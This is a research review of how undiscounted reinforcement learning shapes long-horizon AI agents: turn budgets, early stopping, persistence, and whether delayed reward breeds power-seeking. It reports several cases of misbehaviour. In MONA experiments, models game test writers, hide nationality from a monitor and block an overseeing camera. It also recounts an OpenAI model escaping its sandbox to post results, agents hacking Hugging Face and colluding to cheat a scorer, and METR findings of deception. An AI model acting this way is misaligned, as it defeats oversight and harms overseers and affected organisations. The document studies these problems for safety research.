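With a quarter of the turns, ordinary training gave no advantage on any task, and the 8B model's score on DeepCoder-MT fell from 42.8 to 31.5 per cent. With half the turns, the trained models were ahead on all four tasks at both sizes. The shortest limits make some FrozenLake and BFCL problems impossible, but an agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL problem in one turn, so impossibility doesn't explain the results on those two tasks. Counting the best of eight attempts may hide some improvement, since a model can succeed more consistently without solving any additional problems.

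The agents didn't use their turns well, even though they had information about how few were available. But an agent trained with a fixed limit of 10 turns never started a training task with only two or three, so lack of training on such short limits could explain this.

*BudgetMix*, the method behind the "mixed" columns, provides that practice. For each group of attempts, it picks one of ten turn limits, from a tenth of the full limit to the full limit, and states it in the prompt. An attempt that runs out of turns gets zero reward. Across both model sizes, the four tasks and three algorithms, it improved results by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the full limit, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three-quarters and about 1 at the full limit, so learning to work quickly didn't noticeably reduce the ability to work for longer.

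BudgetMix also rewards finishing sooner. If an agent ignored the stated limit, using another tenth of the full limit would lower its chance of finishing in time by ten percentage points. With a full limit of 50 turns in the running example, the 20-turn direct route fits within seven of the ten limits and the 32-turn setup route within four. Always taking the direct route returns 0.42, and always taking the setup route returns 0.264. An agent that reads the limit can take the setup route when it fits and the direct route when only that one fits, for a return of 0.444. Training with the same varied limits but hiding them from the agent would show how much of the improvement comes from time pressure and how much from knowing the limit.

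Finer feedback also helped under tight turn limits, but only on FrozenLake. With a quarter of the turns, the 4B model scored 38.4 per cent after training with GiGPO and 38.5 with PPO, compared with 28.7 with GRPO. GiGPO applies a discount of γ = 0.95 per turn when it compares single steps, which might encourage speed, but PPO did equally well and Zhu and colleagues list no such discount for it. On DeepCoder-MT, neither method improved on GRPO by more than a fraction of a point.

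### Moving to a looser limit

Pu and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction by running the AppWorld agent described earlier with its training limits of 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens, and again with 100 turns and about 61,000 tokens. The first three rows below are average success rates over four runs, in per cent, and the last two count tasks solved in at least one run.

| Model and test set | 50 turns | 100 turns |
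|---|---|---|
| Base, standard | 22.8 | 32.4 |
| Trained, standard | 79.5 | 83.2 |
| Trained, harder | 54.6 | 66.1 |
| Trained, standard, at least one of four | 89.2 | 93.5 |
| Trained, harder, at least one of four | 67.7 | 82.5 |

The trained model gained most on the hardest tasks and on applications that were absent from training. It evidently hadn't learned a habit that stopped it from benefiting from extra turns and tokens. The same approach also worked in software repair, where a 9-billion-parameter model trained with 80 turns improved from 47.9 to 50.2 per cent when it had more turns and tokens.

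The larger turn budget raised the base model's score on the standard test by 9.6 points and the trained model's by 3.7. But the base model had many more failures to begin with, and the larger budget removed about 12 per cent of them, compared with 18 per cent of the trained model's. The ability to use more turns therefore predates this training, though training may have strengthened it. Some of the gain may come from the change in sampling settings noted earlier, and Pu and colleagues don't report how many successes needed more than 50 turns.

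A tighter limit can have a longer-lasting effect on a model's behavior. The compressed *SIRI* models described earlier kept writing short answers after the token cap rose. Pu and colleagues' limit probably cut off few attempts by the end of training, so it put less pressure on their model to learn to stop early. Loosening a limit might also be easier than tightening it, because an agent given more turns can carry on doing what it already does, whereas an agent given fewer has to get things right sooner.

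### Stopping early and going in circles

Even strong recent models often stop long before they have to. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested models on office-style tasks ranging in size from 64K to 1M. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 78.6 per cent of the smallest tasks and 8.1 per cent of the largest. When it submitted an unsuccessful final answer on the largest tasks, it typically had 96 per cent of its allowance left. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 855 of 1,050 tasks, and in 746 of those failures it submitted an answer rather than running out of room. In one case it stopped after finishing 11 of 81 required pages, having used 172 of 1,715 permitted tool attempts.

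GPT-5.6 Sol's results also varied markedly with the software that ran its tools, so early stopping depends partly on that software. If the developers trained these models without discounting, doing so wasn't enough to make them persist.

Other agents run out of time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested 17 frontier models on command-line tasks that took 239 rounds and 89 minutes on average. Many attempts timed out after partial progress. When agents stopped voluntarily, it was often because they had failed to check their work. *UltraHorizon* (2025) similarly found that some models submitted too soon and others too late.

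Training can increase useless repetition. In *Fathom-DeepResearch*, Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter web-search agent with a reward for correct answers and correct formatting. Under GRPO, its responses grew to an average of 9,000 tokens, and much of the growth came from redundant tool calls. Singh and colleagues blame the reward, which gives no incentive for efficiency. But their modified algorithm, RAPO, used the same reward and averaged 5,000 tokens, with accuracy gains on four benchmarks that ranged from slight to clear. The lack of an efficiency incentive therefore allowed the repetition but was not enough to cause it. When every attempt in a group fails, RAPO sometimes replaces one with an earlier success, which may have prevented the growth.

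Longer attempts sometimes came with higher accuracy. In a second stage, Singh and colleagues reduced the reward for redundant calls and gave failed attempts partial credit for new searches. Responses grew to 14,500 tokens, compared with 5,500 under the plain reward, and accuracy on one benchmark, FRAMES, was 64.8 per cent instead of 58.2.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger agent, with 122 billion parameters, on command-line tasks using PPO with γ = 1 and λ = 1. The agent received a reward only at the end of each attempt, with credit for each check passed. The average attempt grew from 10.4 turns to about 20.7, then levelled off after training step 60. Because reward and test results also improved, they take this growth as a sign that the extra turns were useful. The timing only partly supports this. Training reward rose as attempts grew longer, but success on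 the separate test barely changed between steps 10 and 60. It then rose from about 57 to 64 per cent, or six more tasks out of 89, after attempts had stopped getting longer.

In another of their runs, the software that summarised the agent's history failed 98.3 per cent of the time. The agent forgot what it had done and repeated it, which raised the average number of turns from 22 to 30. Someone who saw only the turn counts might have mistaken this for greater persistence.

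### Three explanations of persistence

An agent might keep working because it has learned to accept delay for a better result, because it has become better at repairing mistakes, or because training never penalized extra turns. All three explanations can be partly true of the same agent.

Better recovery has the most direct support, since Zhu and colleagues compared both versions of a model after the same errors. But agents can also learn to recover without any reward. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* trained its agents purely by imitation of a stronger model. When the worked examples ran to 16K tokens instead of 4K, the number of successes in which the agent overcame a failure rose from 61 to 83. Successful attempts also took 12.7 rounds at 16K, compared with 10.8 at 12K, though the number of successes was almost the same. A model can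 therefore learn both useful persistence and unnecessary extra rounds from its training examples.

The lack of a penalty for taking longer explains why wasteful turns, such as the redundant searches, can survive training, but not why an agent would get better at fixing errors. Learned patience has the least evidence, because no agent in these studies could choose a delay with a known benefit.

The running example could separate the three. Suppose the agent knows how long the setup takes and whether it helps, and the prompt states how many turns remain. The explanations, taken one at a time, predict different behaviour:

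| Situation | Patience | Better recovery | No cost for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 turns left, setup helps | does the setup | same as before training | does the setup out of habit |
| 60 turns left, setup adds nothing | goes directly | same as before training | often does the setup anyway |
| 25 turns left, setup would help but doesn't fit | goes directly | same as before training | starts the setup unless it has learned to heed limits |
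| 60 turns left, planted error | continues if success is still likely | repairs the error more often | continues, perhaps repeating itself |

Skipping the setup with 25 turns left wouldn't show whether the agent is patient, because an agent indifferent to delay can also see that the setup won't fit in the time left. The useless setup is a better test of indifference. The agent should face it many times, since an indifferent agent might still skip it by chance. Comparing the trained agent with its starting model, and with a copy trained at a lower γ, would show whether undiscounted training caused the behaviour.

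An agent that begins a setup it can't finish may have ignored the limit or misjudged how long the work would take. Partway through a task, *BAGEN* (2026) asks an agent whether it can finish within the remaining tokens and, if so, how many more it needs. Asking a separate copy of the agent the same question just before it chooses a route could help distinguish these explanations. It would reveal the agent's estimate without prompting the original to think about time.

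## Judging whether this training produces acquisitive behaviour

An agent that keeps working until it succeeds might use the time to gain access, resources or control that nobody meant it to have. Experiments show that delayed reward can teach a model to undermine its own evaluation to pass a task. The claim that delayed reward also teaches models to seek power for use after the task is still supported mostly by argument.

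### Goals that outlast the episode

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is whatever unit the developers choose to reward, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which training punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training lasts from January to July, no update can depend on what happens more than six months after an action, so the incentivised episode can't exceed six months and may be much shorter.

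A model could still learn a goal that extends beyond the training episode. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might instead learn to pursue as many coins as possible over all time. If both goals lead to the same reward, training cannot directly correct the longer-term one.

Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make such goals at least somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long episodes would be more used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, and a long-term goal could draw on those abilities. He also suspects that a model trained to care about a month is more likely than one trained on five minutes to start caring about the indefinite future, but says he can't justify this intuition. Training on month-long episodes would still penalise a model for giving up reward within the month for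 the sake of something later. It would also penalise a model for ignoring consequences a month away, but not for ignoring the next century.

A discount changes how much the later part of an attempt counts, but not where the attempt ends. Removing the discount therefore makes training sensitive to consequences up to the end of the attempt, but not to consequences after it.

This assumes that reward earned in one attempt doesn't reinforce behaviour in another. Carlsmith describes a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could take a reward of 1 each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient agents learned to take the 1, so their training didn't optimise for reward beyond that day. With Q-learning, however, two of five agents gave up the 1 almost 90 per cent of the time. Developers mostly train language models with policy gradients, which is somewhat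 reassuring, though Carlsmith advises checking each training process instead of assuming that its attempts are separate.

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is less worried about long-term goals. In a June 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that developers wouldn't run reinforcement learning over year-long attempts, but perhaps over "a week or a month at most". In his episode summary, the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, gives the limit as a week and describes it as current practice, but in the transcript Shah is guessing about future training.

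Rohin Shah expects a model trained this way to learn to take any opportunity, including cheating, to get a high score by the end of that period. Trying to take over the world would make sense only for a model with much longer-term goals. He accepts that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, and that no argument rules this out, but he doesn't expect this by default.

Carlsmith and Rohin Shah largely agree about what training directly rewards, but they give different weight to the chance that a model will learn a goal that extends beyond this. A model could do serious harm even without such a goal. Carlsmith points out that a model seeking reward over month-long episodes would have a reason to help seize control of its reward process if doing so would bring it more reward within the month. Shah's argument is therefore more reassuring about power-seeking for distant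 goals than about tampering within a task.

### What changed while Olmo 3 was training

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested saved versions of one open model, Olmo 3 7B Think, from successive stages of its training. The tests used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios covering six behaviours: evading shutdown, breaking into computer systems, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deceiving people. In one scenario, the model is helping organise a climate conference and has to explain how it would handle sceptics who might disrupt the event.

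GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 1 for signs of acquisitive behaviour. The *instrumental rate* is the percentage of replies that scored at least 0.5. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same replies. The table shows seven of the 16 versions.

| Stage of training | Replies flagged by GPT-4o, of 76 | Instrumental rate | Average GPT-4o score | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
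| After imitating worked examples | 19 | 25.0% | 0.303 | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% | 0.387 | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 0.376 | 65.8% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 0.420 | 55.3% |
| RLVR, step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 0.388 | 61.8% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 0.287 | 77.6% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% | 0.224 | 88.2% |

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning began. Preference training added 10 flagged replies, and the first 200 steps of RLVR added 6. Preference training used pairs of finished answers, one from a strong model and one from a weak one, so delayed reward can't explain its effect. The peak at step 200 may be partly due to chance, since the count was 26 at step 175 and 29 at step 275.

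The fall by the end is better supported. The final version dropped 13 of the flagged replies given by the version that had only imitated examples, and added 3 new ones. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The fall is also significant in the paper's own tests, although the p-values in its abstract and main text don't match. The rate of flagged replies fell by more than half, but the average score fell by only about a quarter, so the 0.5 cut-off for flagging makes the change look larger. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model showed a similar fall, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

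Alparslan and colleagues describe the judges' agreement, 68.75 per cent on average, as moderate, and suggest that the final replies were easier to classify. A simpler explanation is that Gemini, the second judge, probably found almost no instrumental behaviour at any stage, or else its scoring failed. In either case, its scores don't confirm the rise or the fall. GPT-4o flagged 9 of the final 76 replies, and the judges agreed on the other 67, exactly as they would if Gemini had flagged none. Agreement in the table's first row also matches what it would be if Gemini had flagged none, and agreement in the remaining rows is within three percentage points of that. In the first and last rows, the average gap between the judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini's scores were all close to zero.

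The training recipe in *Olmo 3* (2025) is effectively undiscounted, because each answer receives one reward, every token in it gets the same advantage, and the formula has no γ. The recipe has no KL penalty, and it divides the loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which avoids the bias from dividing by each answer's own length. Answers could run to about 32,000 tokens and averaged more than 10,000.

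About a fifth of the prompts were general conversation, for which another language model scored each answer. The rest were mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks that a program could check. Training on the conversation scores could have taught the model to avoid sinister-sounding replies, so the verifiable rewards may not have caused the fall. Alparslan and colleagues mention the constraint of staying close to a reference model as another possible explanation, but the rate fell during the reinforcement-learning stage, which had no KL penalty.

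The test also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, about a tenth the length of the average training answer. This may have cut off some replies before the model finished reasoning, in which case a change in how it began its reasoning could alter the rate. More importantly, the model never had anything to acquire, because it wrote one answer to each problem in training and only described what it would do in the test. The study is evidence that undiscounted training on single answers doesn't always make a model's stated plans more power-seeking, but it doesn't show what happens when an agent spends hundreds of turns using tools.

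Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval in 2025 to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Comparing saved versions of one model, such as Olmo 3, avoids most of the differences that complicate comparisons between separate models. But it doesn't isolate the effect of discounting, because every version of Olmo 3 comes from the same undiscounted run.

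### Stopping later reward from reinforcing earlier steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the closest controlled test of whether delayed credit teaches models to take harmful setup steps. It compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that reinforces each step using only that step's own reward, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0 between steps. An overseer can also reward a step for how useful it looks for the rest of the task, so that the model still learns to plan ahead. Both groups of models received identical rewards and differed only in whether a later reward reinforced an earlier step.

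In the first experiment, the model being trained wrote tests for a programming problem, and another language model judged whether the tests were correct. The first model then wrote a program and earned reward if the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The MONA models earned less measured reward but solved more of the problems. This pattern held over ten training runs of each kind.

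Writing a weak test is a setup step because it makes the second reward easier to get. Only ordinary training reinforces the step for that reason.

In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone instead, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply but the MONA model's did not.

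The language models had only two steps in each task, so Farquhar and colleagues used a simple grid world to study longer sequences. An agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent took reward into account. With accurate approval from the overseer, an agent that looked only one step ahead did the task properly, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. A penalty of 0.01 per step didn't stop them from blocking it.

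These results show that a model can learn a harmful setup step from later reward. But the experiments compared training without delayed credit to training with ordinary delayed credit, not γ = 1 to a slightly lower value. In the two-step tasks, γ = 0.99 per step would leave 99 per cent of the second reward, so the model would presumably learn the same behaviour.

A moderate discount could remove useful preparation while leaving cheating worthwhile. In the running example, 12 turns of honest setup raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.66, which is worth the delay only if γ is above about 0.992 per turn. If 12 turns spent gaining control of the checking program raised the chance of passing from 0.60 to 1, they would be worth the delay at any γ above about 0.958. At γ = 0.97, training would therefore favour tampering most, then the direct route, then honest setup.

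David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, discussed a weakness of the programming experiment on Daniel Filan's podcast. The model that rated the tests was told to judge only their correctness, but Lindner thinks it also slightly favoured thorough ones. Without that bias, trivial tests would earn as much as thorough ones in the first step, and MONA would do nothing to discourage them. The team didn't run the experiment without the bias. Both groups had the same rater, so its bias can't by itself explain why they behaved differently, but it may partly explain why the MONA models wrote good tests. Lindner argues that the bias is realistic, because a human overseer would also tend to find the setup for a cheat odd, even without knowing what it was for.

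Harmful setup can also return when γ is 0. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded the first step according to the decision that a separate, fixed model made from the rewritten application. The trained model again learned to convey nationality. Its update ignored later rewards, but the first step's own reward now depended on a later decision. Preventing this kind of setup therefore requires checking what each reward measures as well as the discount.

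The overseer's forward-looking rewards may create a separate risk. Carlsmith warns that rewarding short-term behaviour for its expected long-term results could give a model goals that extend well beyond the episode. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA only removes an incentive from reinforcement learning, so a model that already tends to cheat over several steps might continue to do so. They also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, because it can't reinforce a good plan that the overseer fails to recognise. They don't recommend it for current systems because they consider the risks from today's models limited.

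None of the three tasks lets a model collect money, permissions or computing power that would be useful for many purposes. A more direct test would give agents a long task with several optional permissions, some helpful for the task, some useless, and some useful only after the episode. Researchers could train copies at γ = 1, at γ = 0.97 and with no delayed credit, then count how often each takes the permissions that don't help with the task. Taking only the helpful ones would be ordinary preparation. If the undiscounted agents took the others more often than their starting model and the other copies did, that would be evidence of a general tendency to acquire.

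### Long-running agents in 2026

Developers have also seen unwanted persistence outside controlled experiments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model trained for long-running tasks. During an evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox's restrictions, then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

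OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then restored limited access after adding new evaluations, further training and a monitor that reviews an agent's entire run. It also found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. Some of the unwanted behaviour may therefore have come from losing track of a rule rather than from a stronger drive to finish.

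The *June 2026 progress report* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to complete the work or make it look complete. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

A more serious incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel, and some coordinated for days to make an evaluation's scorer accept cheated results. Their focus on the scorer fits Rohin Shah's prediction that models will learn to seek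 a high score within the period they train on. The incident also shows that agents can do serious harm without a goal that lasts for years.

OpenAI's account of its long-running model doesn't give the discount, the reward or the length of the training episodes. Its mention that such models may act for days or even weeks describes how people use them. If OpenAI also trained the earlier models without a discount, as is usual in published work, discounting can't explain why they gave up and the newer one didn't. The newer model was also more capable, and its training was aimed at long tasks.

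METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents and investigate how the agents' motives arose from training and deployment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Logs from the original agents can show what the agents were trying to do, but not whether a discount would have made them stop. To find out whether the discount factor γ contributed, investigators would need to train a second copy of the model with only γ changed and run it in the same environment.
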